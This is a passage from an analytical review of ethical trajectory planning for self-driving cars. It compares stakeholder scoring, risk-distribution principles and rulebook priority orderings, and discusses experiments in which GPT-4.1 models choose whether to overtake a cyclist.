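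Suryana and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants strict rule-keeping may sometimes have to adjust the balance term, B, as well as the weights. But under their formula, adjusting B cannot change the order of the candidates unless it makes them all tie at zero. A reviewer can use B to spot a lopsided set of weights. A safeguard for neglected parties would have to use each party's score for each trajectory, as the supervision system does when it checks the lowest score.

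### Four ways to deal with a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues tested the trajectory score in a simulation of the cyclist case, which they adapted from a video of a Tesla. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide. There is no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues had themselves described the small-gap path as prioritising the passenger, with limited concern for the cyclist and regulator.

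They then varied the weights and mapped which manoeuvre won under each combination. The large gap wins when the cyclist has enough weight, and the car stays behind when the regulator does. Near the borders between these regions, a small change in the weights switches the car from one manoeuvre to another. Suryana and colleagues conclude that no trajectory is best under all weights, and that developers need to choose the weights carefully and openly.

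Treating the parties equally favours the closest pass to the person with the least protection, which is uncomfortable. The shape of the curves probably explains much of this. Suppose a car alongside the cyclist moves from 1 to 2 metres away from her, and so from 0.5 to 1.5 metres over the line. The safety part of her score rises from 0.25 to 0.30, while the regulator's score falls from 0.90 to 0.74. With equal weights, the wider pass loses about three times as much as it gains. The cyclist's curve is so flat at this range because it starts falling at 8 metres, a sensible distance for a car behind her but not for one beside her.

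Averaging over time also raises the score of a close pass. If the cyclist's score is 0.25 for the 2 seconds the car is beside her and 1 for the rest of a 20-second trajectory, her average is 0.93. Extending the trajectory to 40 seconds raises it to 0.96, although the pass is just as close. The dissertation mentions that designers could replace the simple average with another way of combining the scores. Using the score from the worst moment would stop a long quiet stretch from offsetting a frightening pass, but the cyclist's score would still barely differ between one metre and two.

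There is some evidence that people do not judge driving by its average. Suryana analysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Drivers did not necessarily feel unsafe when the software failed to brake or change lanes as they wanted, but they always reported low trust and feeling unsafe when it failed to do what they expected in a dangerous situation. In a driving simulator, George and colleagues found that 24 drivers felt less understood by the car when its steering opposed theirs. Both studies covered only drivers, so it is still unknown whether the cyclist's curve matches what cyclists feel.

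Equal weighting is also a problem. Each party's score runs from 0 to 1, so a completely fed-up passenger counts as much as a terrified cyclist. Suryana and colleagues list this as a key limitation and say that real situations often call for more weight on safety or regulation. The specialists they interviewed put the safety of vulnerable road users first, which equal weights don't reflect. Suryana and colleagues also note that a police officer may not see compliance as a matter of degree, since a car has either crossed the line or not.

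They reply to the worry about the winning manoeuvre by saying that the method "does not endorse such violations" but reveals tensions between the parties. They compare it to a driver who mounts a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, which is technically illegal but arguably serves the common good. This is a good defence of the separate scores. They suggest that an authority approving a new vehicle could score its planned trajectories without seeing the company's source code. The authority could also work backwards from the path a car selected to the weights that would justify it. If a car regularly squeezed past cyclists, the company would have to defend either those weights or the curves.

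The reply is less convincing for the total because it concerns the broken traffic rule, whereas the cyclist would complain about the gap. It also depends on a person looking at the results. In the vehicle design the dissertation describes, the planner selects the trajectory with the highest total and passes it to the controller. Suryana used this selection only for comparison, but a car built that way would carry out the close pass.

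These are mostly faults in the numbers, and the Delft group can correct them without abandoning the idea. A separate threshold for passing distance, a measure of actual delay and a larger weight for the cyclist might well rank the wide overtake first. Because the method is explicit, an outsider can find the faults with a calculator, which is rarely possible with a tuned cost function.

### Testing a model that has no readable cost function

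The trajectory score needs a set of candidate paths that engineers can inspect. Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Such a model can explain its decision fluently, but the explanation may have had no influence on the decision. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the tracking condition by giving a model human reasons and checking whether its decision changes.

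They used three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They left out GPT-5.2, which was already available, because of cost and access. Each model received a dashboard image from a driving simulator and a written description of the scene. The scene was again the cyclist case, with no other traffic, and the car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. The researchers used overtaking as the reference answer because most of the specialists they had interviewed recommended it.

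In some runs the instructions also listed 13 kinds of human reason drawn from the interviews, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The model always had to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against one another. Some instructions also told the model to reason step by step or to compare the two options as separate branches. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model chose to overtake.

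| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task and human reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Task, reasons and step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Task, reasons and comparison of branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

No model overtook without the human reasons in its prompt, even when told to reason step by step or compare branches. With them, the two larger models overtook in at least half of the runs. *CARE-Drive* says in its abstract that the test shows whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but disclaims any causal finding in its discussion section. The disclaimer seems too modest in one respect, because adding the reasons clearly changed the answers, given that the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

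It is unclear which part of the text had this effect. The model received all 13 reasons at once, along with a policy that made legality one of several considerations to weigh. A model that had treated the solid line as an absolute ban may have taken this policy as permission to cross it. Testing each reason separately, or testing a statement that the law can sometimes give way without including the reasons, would help show which part mattered.

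### Which circumstances moved the decision

Suryana and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 with the comparison of branches for the next stage because it agreed with the specialists most reliably across several scenes. Since they selected it for that agreement, the agreement is not independent evidence of good judgement. Testing whether its decisions change sensibly with the situation is more informative.

The researchers added an oncoming car and varied five things: the time to a collision with it, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist, and whether the model had to keep its explanation to a few sentences. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, for a total of 3,600 decisions. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome.

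In the fitted baseline, the oncoming car is 1.7 seconds away, nobody is waiting behind, the passenger is not in a hurry, the car has followed the cyclist for 12 seconds, and the explanation can be any length. The estimated probability of overtaking is 12.4%. The table shows how the odds of overtaking change when one factor changes. An odds ratio above 1 means the change makes overtaking more likely.

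| Change from the baseline | Probability of overtaking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car is 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% | 20.4 |
| Another car is waiting behind | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% | 0.42 |
| Car has followed for 24 seconds | 11.9% | 0.95 |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% | 0.015 |

GPT-4.1 was much more likely to overtake when the safety margin to the oncoming car was larger, which is reassuring. Its response to the car behind also makes sense, because that car's driver has a reason to want the obstruction gone. But the model was less likely to overtake when the passenger was in a hurry, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Following time had no statistically significant effect, although it lowers the passenger's and the cyclist's scores in the supervision system. On this evidence, GPT-4.1 responded to the danger of overtaking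 but hardly at all to the drawbacks of staying behind.

The limit on explanation length had the largest effect, although it is not a human reason. When GPT-4.1 had to answer in a few sentences, it almost never overtook when a car was approaching, however far away. Whoever sets the length limit may therefore influence the manoeuvre more than the passenger or the cyclist does.

The earlier comparison of scenes has other odd results. With unlimited explanations, GPT-4.1 overtook in 77% of runs on an empty road and in 93% when a car was approaching 8.5 seconds away. Suryana and colleagues count the 93% as strong agreement with the specialists, but the specialists recommended overtaking when the opposite lane was empty. Drivers do overtake cyclists with margins smaller than 8.5 seconds, so the decision may have been safe, but it is hard to see why an oncoming car would be a reason to overtake.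 A car waiting behind lowered the rate to 40% on an otherwise empty road but raised it in the later test with oncoming traffic.

The researchers also connected the model to a simulated car in CARLA. They had to keep its explanations short, because short answers took about 4 to 6 seconds to generate and answers with no length limit took 17 to 20. An oncoming car 8.5 seconds away would have passed before the longer answer was ready. They asked the model for each decision twice, and a third time if the answers differed. The car overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind when another vehicle was coming.

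## Comparing the risk that each road user bears

Unlike the Delft scores, risk has a common unit for comparing a passenger's loss with a cyclist's, because it is the expected severity of a collision. For example, a developer can compare the chance of a broken leg inside the car with the chance of one outside it.

Engineers can estimate risk from crash records and traffic predictions without asking road users how they feel, so they can include people nobody will ever ask, such as a four-year-old at the kerb or a driver about to come round the bend. Comparing risks also shows who bears more risk for another person's convenience. If the car saves its passenger two seconds by passing closer to a cyclist, it increases the cyclist's risk.

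Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich point out in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, so companies have an incentive to build such cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that fairness rules out programming a car to put its own occupants systematically ahead of people in other vehicles. According to Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), European Union legislation from 2022 similarly forbids fully automated vehicles from giving the lives of people outside lower priority than the lives of people inside. A regulator can hardly check compliance with that rule without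 separate risk figures for the two groups.

### A car between a truck and a cyclist

The basic calculation is a multiplication:

risk to a person = probability of a collision × harm to that person if it happens

Geisslinger illustrates this comparison with a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. The numbers below are invented. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, hitting the cyclist causes her a harm of 0.5, and hitting the truck causes the car's passenger a harm of 0.2. The example ignores the truck driver and any injury to the passenger from hitting the bicycle. All figures are per million passes.

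| Car's position | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with truck | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 50 | 10 | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Middle | 20 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Close to the truck | 14 | 40 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Moving from the middle towards the truck cuts the cyclist's risk from 10 to 7 but raises the passenger's from 4 to 8. Moving towards the cyclist instead cuts the passenger's risk from 4 to 2 but raises the cyclist's from 10 to 25. A car designed to minimize only its passenger's risk would therefore drive close to the cyclist, and someone watching a single pass would not notice anything wrong.

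### Five principles in one planner

The Munich planner, published in a journal in 2023, makes this calculation for every road user it detects and every candidate trajectory. A neural network predicts where each road user will probably go and how uncertain the prediction is, which gives the probability of a collision. The harm depends mostly on how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed. When A and B collide, A's share of the change is

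mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B)

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle, she undergoes 94% of their combined change in speed. If the same car hits a 15-tonne truck, the car undergoes 91%. A formula fitted to American crash records estimates the probability of serious injury from the change in speed and the area of impact, with separate versions for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The planner deliberately ignores age and gender. The formula also has no input for the number of people in a vehicle, so a full minibus counts the same as an empty one of equal weight.

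Each road user's risk for the whole trajectory is their highest risk at any moment. This avoids a weakness of the Delft average, which can be low despite a close pass if the trajectory includes a long stretch of low risk.

Four principles then enter the risk cost:

- The *Bayes* principle favours the lowest average risk across all road users.
- The *equality* principle favours small differences in risk between them.
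- The *maximin* principle favours the trajectory whose worst possible harm is mildest, however unlikely that harm is.
- The *responsibility* principle discounts the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

In one line:

risk cost = w₁ × (average risk − responsibility discount) + w₂ × average difference in risk + w₃ × (worst possible harm)^γ

The weights here set how much influence the developer gives each principle, not each party. The exponent γ is at least 1, which shrinks the last term because harm never exceeds 1. In ordinary driving, the planner adds penalties for slow progress and an uncomfortable ride, and selects the trajectory with the lowest total.

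The fifth principle is a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. The planner may exceed this limit only if every available trajectory does, and it then considers only risk, ignoring progress and comfort, until a trajectory below the limit becomes available. Geisslinger shows the effect with a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtakes when there is no limit but stays behind the scooter when the limit is one in ten million, although no rule about overtaking has changed. The result also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it cannot properly assess the danger and may start overtaking without foreseeing the risk. A limit this small also requires very accurate estimates of rare events, and Geisslinger acknowledges that the prediction model places some road users outside the drivable area and so underestimates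 collisions.

The responsibility principle is the most troubling of the five. Geisslinger and his colleagues include it to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. But suppose the cyclist in the example has broken a rule and the planner discounts her risk by 90%. The total cost is then 4.5 close to the cyclist, 5 in the middle and 8.7 close to the truck, so the car moves towards her. The planner's designers concede that it also cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. They don't fix the size of the discount, but cap it just below 100%.

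(The preprint's formula divides the average risk by the number of road users but does not divide the discount. With ten road users, any discount above 10% would reward the car for endangering the person responsible. The text describes the opposite aim, so this is presumably a slip.)

### What the simulations found

The researchers ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a baseline whose cost function leaves out risk. The dissertation repeats the test with weights from an online survey and adds planners that each follow one principle. The table gives the total harm from the simulated collisions. "Everyone else" includes pedestrians and cyclists.

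| Planner | Car's occupants | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the safety gain comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halves the harm. Replacing the selfish planner with the combined principles barely changes total harm but cuts harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the car itself, whose occupants do suffer slightly more. But subtracting pedestrians and cyclists from "everyone else" shows that harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23, about twice the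 increase for the car's occupants.

The Bayes principle alone does almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists as the full combination, and better overall. The equality principle protects them best, but mostly by shifting risk to the car's occupants. On these figures, the case for combining principles has to rest on fairness in particular situations rather than on lower total harm. The simulations produced few accidents, so the small differences between planners may be due to chance.

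Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the combined planner lowered total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. Tightening the limit to one in a million raised it to 12.73. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the car could cause a collision by slowing down or stopping that real road users would have avoided. For the same reason, the researchers did not test the responsibility principle, which is meant to change how people behave.

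Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich measure of risk to train a driving agent by trial and error. The agent learns to drive efficiently while keeping its accumulated risk below a limit, and they report that it creates less risk than the methods they compared it with. However, they estimated the danger to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths these people actually took in the recordings, with random noise added, and a car on the road would not have that information.

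### Principles that pull apart

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the Munich planner in a comment in the same journal. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another.

The maximin principle is a good example of what can go wrong when a principle is used outside its original context. Geisslinger and his colleagues trace it to John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing their society's basic institutions without knowing their own position in it or the odds of ending up in any given one. Focusing on the worst outcome makes some sense when nobody knows the odds. The planner does estimate the odds, but its maximin term doesn't use them. In the simulations, the planner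 that used only this principle did almost as much harm as the baseline.

The principles also conflict in the example of the truck and the cyclist. The Bayes principle selects the middle position, where the total risk is lowest. The equality principle selects the position close to the truck, where the two risks are 7 and 8. The maximin principle ranks the three positions equally, because the worst outcome in each is hitting the cyclist at the same speed. Under this principle, the car would slow down. Geisslinger found that the trajectories selected by these principles usually differ little, but that in some scenarios they are more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

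His dissertation suggests a reply. He argues that any principle used alone gives counterintuitive results in some scenario, so a planner needs several. He offers the framework as an engineer's improvement on existing planners, not as a complete ethical theory, and suggests using the scenarios where the principles diverge most as test cases. This reasonably answers the charge of conflict, since a weighted sum is meant to settle conflicts. But it makes the weights decisive, and the original paper does not specify what they should be. It also does not answer the charge about context, because a principle that makes no sense for choosing a trajectory still makes no sense when given a small weight.

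Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. According to Hölzer's (2025) review, *Enter Technico*, they argue that the public has to decide whom such cars should save.

### Risk from the other driver's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that planners usually estimate risk only from the car's point of view. They define risk from each road user's perspective and give two reasons why it can differ between the two parties to the same collision.

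The same manoeuvre can pose different risks to different road users, partly because a collision can injure some more severely than others. A car that drives into another car's door is likely to hurt the people behind the door more than its own occupants. The risks also differ because road users have different information. Suppose an autonomous car overtakes a slower car, passing through its driver's blind spot, and cuts in front. The autonomous car's sensors have tracked the slower car throughout, so its planner rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the slower car's driver has had no chance to anticipate it.

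Tolksdorf and colleagues write that the Munich planner accounts for neither the difference in knowledge nor the difference in severity. They are right about knowledge, but their criticism about severity seems too harsh, because the Munich harm formula assigns very different harm to a cyclist and a car's occupants in the same collision.

Their own planner can minimise any of three costs, each added up over the next moments of the plan:

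- egoistic cost = average, over the other road users, of the risk to the car from a collision with each of them
- altruistic cost = average, over the other road users, of the risk that the car poses to each of them
- collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) ÷ 2

The collective cost is close to the Bayes principle, with each risk estimated from the perspective of the road user who bears it. The planner estimates other road users' risk on the assumption that they expect the car roughly where it plans to go, with varying degrees of uncertainty. The researchers also penalise straying from the planned route and speed, so the car cannot minimise risk simply by parking.

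The planner was tested in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 from recordings of an American highway. Each scenario was run once with the egoistic cost function and three times with each of the altruistic and collective ones, with the other road users' uncertainty about the car set to low, moderate or high. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars waited for it to pass. In one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the others' uncertainty was low, but slowed and took a larger gap further back when it was higher.

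Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent, depending on the level of uncertainty. The car's own risk rose by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The purely altruistic setting had the worst overall risk because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making other road users much safer than the collective setting did.

A planner should do well on the cost it minimises, so the size of the trade-off and its small effect on travel are more informative. At the T-junctions, the car covered an average of 52.3 metres with the egoistic setting and between 51.7 and 52.0 with the collective one. With the altruistic setting and high uncertainty, it covered only 46.4. If these results hold in real traffic, the collective setting would substantially reduce other people's risk while delaying the passenger very little.

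That condition is far from certain, because the other road users did not react to the car. A real driver might brake when the car cuts in, or take advantage of a car that always gives way. The researchers also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, at the same level for everyone in a scenario, because models that predict what other people expect of a car are still at an early stage. They also changed the severity model, which made the two perspectives more alike. None of the three groups of scenarios tests how a car passes a cyclist.

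It is also unclear how closely risk "from the other's perspective" matches what the other person feels. A driver who does not know that a car is in her blind spot feels safe, but the planner rates her risk as high. That rating is sensible for preventing collisions, because she cannot avoid a car she does not expect, but it would be a poor measure of fear.

### Giving some people's harm more weight

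The collective cost counts a unit of risk equally, whoever bears it. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose Ethical Valence Theory, which treats people differently. Every road user has a *claim* on the car not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each person also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable society finds it to protect that person. The valence affects how much weight the car gives the person's claim. A *moral profile* then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else.

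One proposal calculates harm by multiplying the change in speed by a number for the person's physical vulnerability. Its sample ranking puts children on foot first, then older pedestrians, then young and old passengers, then other adults. It also gives two sample profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest rank unless the car's passengers would be severely injured, while "threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless someone with a higher rank would be severely injured.

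In the paper's worked case, a car must hit another car, a child on foot or a wall. At 54 kilometres per hour, the altruistic car hits the child and the egoistic car hits the wall. Every collision at that speed passes the threshold for severe injury, so each profile switches to its exception, which is why the names seem reversed. At 27 kilometres per hour, hitting the child or the wall stays below the threshold, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the child. Whom the car protects therefore changes abruptly at a threshold that somebody chose, even though harm rises smoothly with speed.

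Evans and colleagues present this as a "what if" study and do not recommend these settings. They note that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions by age or gender, which would rule out their sample ranking. Ranking people by type of road user might be allowed, since pedestrians and cyclists are more vulnerable, but it would count vulnerability twice because the harm calculation already includes it. They also discuss Goodall's example of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that minimises harm would hit the one with the helmet, which gives riders a reason not to wear one.

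The theory applies only when every available action endangers the passengers, endangers someone else or breaks a traffic rule. Following the cyclist at a safe distance does none of these, so the theory doesn't apply there. A planner for everyday driving could still use the idea by multiplying each person's risk by a weight, which the developer chooses to set that person's influence. If the cyclist's risk counted double in the earlier example, the totals would be 52 close to her, 24 in the middle and 22 close to the truck, so the best position would move from the middle towards the truck. Such a weight is easier to defend than a ranking by age, because its effect on each person's risk is visible and changes gradually.

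### What risk leaves out

If the car follows the cyclist at a safe distance to the end of the road, nobody bears much risk of a collision. A planner that minimised only risk would keep following, however late the passenger was. The Munich planner therefore adds a separate penalty for slow progress. Someone then has to decide how much extra risk to accept to save a minute, which is the kind of choice that a common unit was supposed to make easier.

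Fear is harder to add. The Munich planner's comfort cost penalises sharp acceleration, which the passenger feels, but has no term for a cyclist's discomfort at having a car behind her. Her fear may depend on noise, how long the car has been there and her recent experiences. A measure of risk won't capture that fear when it differs from the risk she faces.

Obstructing other drivers delays them and also creates risk, because those stuck behind the car may attempt a dangerous pass. One of the specialists in the Delft interviews wanted the car to overtake for roughly this reason. But neither the Munich planner nor the one by Tolksdorf and colleagues counts collisions between other road users, so the car's risk figures would omit a head-on crash behind it even if its slowness caused the crash. They would also omit the drivers' lost time.

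A planner that accounts for risk will often obey traffic rules without being programmed to, because breaking them often adds risk. But crossing a solid line into an empty lane adds almost none, so the planner may cross to give a cyclist more room. A developer could add a penalty for crossing, but would then have to decide how much risk of injury to the cyclist to accept to keep the car on its own side.

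## Ranking priorities instead of adding them up

A developer who adds a penalty for crossing a solid line to a penalty for risk has set a rate at which one can be traded for the other. Many people think some trades should never be allowed, such as accepting a higher chance of hitting someone to save a passenger time. A weighted sum cannot rule out that trade, because a long enough delay outweighs any fixed increase in risk.

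A car that ranks its priorities first minimises whatever matters most, such as the chance of a collision, and considers the next priority only to choose between trajectories that tie. People who disagree about numerical weights can sometimes still agree on a ranking. A passenger and a cyclist may never agree on how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth, but both probably accept that not hitting the cyclist comes first. A ranking also makes decisions easier to explain, because an engineer can name the rule that decided between two trajectories.

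### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its self-driving cars. In the paper, a *rule* is a function that takes everything that happens on a trajectory, including what other road users do, and returns zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. Rules can also cover comfort and route length.

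The choice of violation score matters because the car will sometimes have to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores any speeding as 1, a car that has to speed can't improve its score by speeding less. Censi and colleagues suggest using the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it can no longer avoid hitting someone. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of scoring lane-keeping by the car's maximum distance over the line, which makes a metre over for one second as bad as a metre over for a minute.

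A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order of priority. For any two rules, one can rank above the other, they can rank equally, or the order can leave them incomparable. The comparison then works like this:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y.

If every rule has its own rank, they form a lexicographic order, named after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match.

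In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can't stop in time for an obstacle but can swerve across a double solid line. The collision rule ranks above the line rule, so the car crosses. They then add an oncoming vehicle in the other lane and split the collision rule in two, so that avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause. Now the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. That seems right in this case, but ranking fault before harm means that avoiding a scrape for which the car is at fault would take priority over avoiding a severe crash that someone else causes, which might suit the operator's legal interests better than the interests of the people in the crash.

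### A weighted sum and a ranking that disagree

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist, and its rulebook has three rules, from highest to lowest priority: avoid a collision, keep 1.5 metres of clearance, and stay in the lane. (The British Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres at up to 30 miles per hour.) The numbers below are invented. The collision column gives collisions per million passes. The clearance column gives the metres missing from the gap times the 2 seconds the car spends beside the cyclist, and the lane column gives the metres over the line times the 6 seconds the car spends there. For the sum, the developer sets how much influence each rule has by giving collision a weight of 4, clearance 2 and lane 1.

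| Way of passing | Collision | Clearance | Lane | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 3 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Half a metre over the line | 2 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| One metre over the line | 2 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The ranking eliminates squeezing past because it does worse on the collision rule. The other two options tie on that rule, so the ranking compares them on clearance, and the car passes a full metre over the line. Lane violation doesn't affect the choice. Under the weighted sum, the car goes only half a metre over, because the three extra units of lane violation from going further outweigh the one unit of clearance gained.

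The developer can fix this by making the clearance weight more than three times the lane weight. But on a wet road the car may move out and back more gradually and spend 12 seconds over the line. This doubles the lane violations, so the clearance weight must be more than six times the lane weight, and a ratio tuned on one road can therefore fail on another.

### When weights can stand in for a ranking

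Weights can always reproduce a ranking if the violations come in a limited number of steps. If no violation in the table can exceed 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 turn the rows into the three-digit numbers 320, 213 and 206. The pass a metre over the line gets the lowest number, as the ranking requires, and no lower digit can outweigh a higher one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses a binary version of this method. It rounds each violation into steps and combines the steps into one number that an ordinary planner can minimise. The rounding removes differences smaller than a step.

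Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that, without rounding, no formula can in general turn the ranking into a single score. This follows from a classic argument about infinite sets. Suppose a formula gave every pair of collision and clearance violations a score that matched the ranking. For each collision value, the scores for clearance violations of 0 and 1 would be the ends of an interval. Intervals for different collision values could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contained. But there are more possible collision values than fractions, so no such formula exists.

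A planner only needs a formula that picks the same best trajectory as the ranking, not one that reproduces the whole ranking. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric condition for this in convex problems, where a trajectory halfway between two possible ones is also possible and never scores worse than their average. The simplest case has one rule, staying in the lane, ranked above speed and comfort. Suppose that near the ranking's choice, the car would gain λ in speed and comfort for every metre it strays over the line. If the penalty is *w* per metre, straying by *s* metres gains λ*s* but incurs a penalty of *ws*, so any finite *w* larger than λ keeps the car in its lane, exactly as the ranking does.

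Many planners square the violation instead, because smooth penalties are easier to minimise. Straying then costs *ws*², and the best distance to stray is

s = λ / (2w)

The violation is above zero for every finite weight. Doubling the weight only halves the violation, because squaring a tiny violation makes its penalty almost zero.

Hajieghrary and colleagues then looked for exact weights in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving. Engineers usually weight safety far above legality and legality far above comfort, and the planner they tested used 100:10:1. Of 14 types of driving scenario, 11 had a usable range of weights, and in nine of those the middle of the range was close to 1:1:1 or 2:1:1. A separate check found two scenarios in which the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, while the usual rule of thumb gave 10. The ranking therefore holds only if each weight, including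 those for low-priority rules, exceeds what the car could gain by breaking that rule in that scene, and large gaps between the weights don't ensure this.

The weights also stopped working quickly. No single set worked at every sampled moment in any of the 14 scenarios, and weights computed at one moment were valid at another in only 85 of 219 comparisons. In one episode sampled every tenth of a second, the typical set failed by the next sample, and the longest any set worked was 0.3 seconds. The rules constraining the car changed at almost every step. These results come from one simulator and one vehicle model, but they make it hard to believe that a fixed set of tuned weights amounts to a ranking.

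### Running a rulebook in traffic

The direct way to obey a ranking is to solve the planning problem once for each priority. The planner minimises safety violations, keeps only the trajectories that achieve that minimum, minimises legal violations among those, and so on. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared this cascade with a planner that gave every rule the same weight, in 16 simulated scenarios with five variations each. The cascade did better in 12 of the 16 scenarios, judged by the highest priority on which the two planners clearly differed. With equal weights, the car typically overlapped another vehicle in seven scenarios. The cascade eliminated the overlap in six and nearly eliminated it in the seventh, though it introduced a small overlap in another scenario.

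This made the ride less comfortable for passengers, with comfort violations rising by a median of 595.7 percent, to about seven times their earlier level. The cascade also took between 5 and 10 seconds per decision in unoptimised research code, but a car needs a decision about every tenth of a second.

A planner from the same group of researchers, at the truck-automation company Torc Robotics, is fast enough. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. They give the tiers weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1, respectively, and optimize all four at once. The planner makes ten decisions a second. With a time limit on calculations, the median took 28 milliseconds and the longest 104, on a workstation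 rather than a car's onboard computer.

The researchers tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data. It complied with 16 safety and regulatory rules 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for a replay of the recorded human drivers and less than 92 percent for two other planners. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight, the planner's shortfall against the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points, so the tiers seem to matter. The planner fell further behind the human drivers on some individual rules. For example, it strayed into bicycle lanes in 1.9 percent of time steps, compared with 1.0 percent for the human drivers.

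Hajieghrary and colleagues are clear that their weights only bias the planner towards the ranking. A large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small safety violation. They also square the violations, which rules out an exact match whenever a rule is holding the car back. What a regulator or investigator gets in return is a log of how far each rule gave way in every decision. The planner relaxed its route rule in about 17 percent of steps and its collision rule in 2.5 percent. (The collision rule demands a buffer of 3 metres, so relaxing it does not mean hitting anything.)

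Penlington and colleagues propose a compromise that starts with all the rules and gradually reduces the weights of the lower-priority ones as the calculation proceeds. A cascade can settle too early on one solution, such as braking behind an obstacle when a small swerve would have satisfied every rule. The gradual method did better than the cascade in their driving case study, but their proof of convergence covers only the highest-priority rule.

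### Trivial gains at the top

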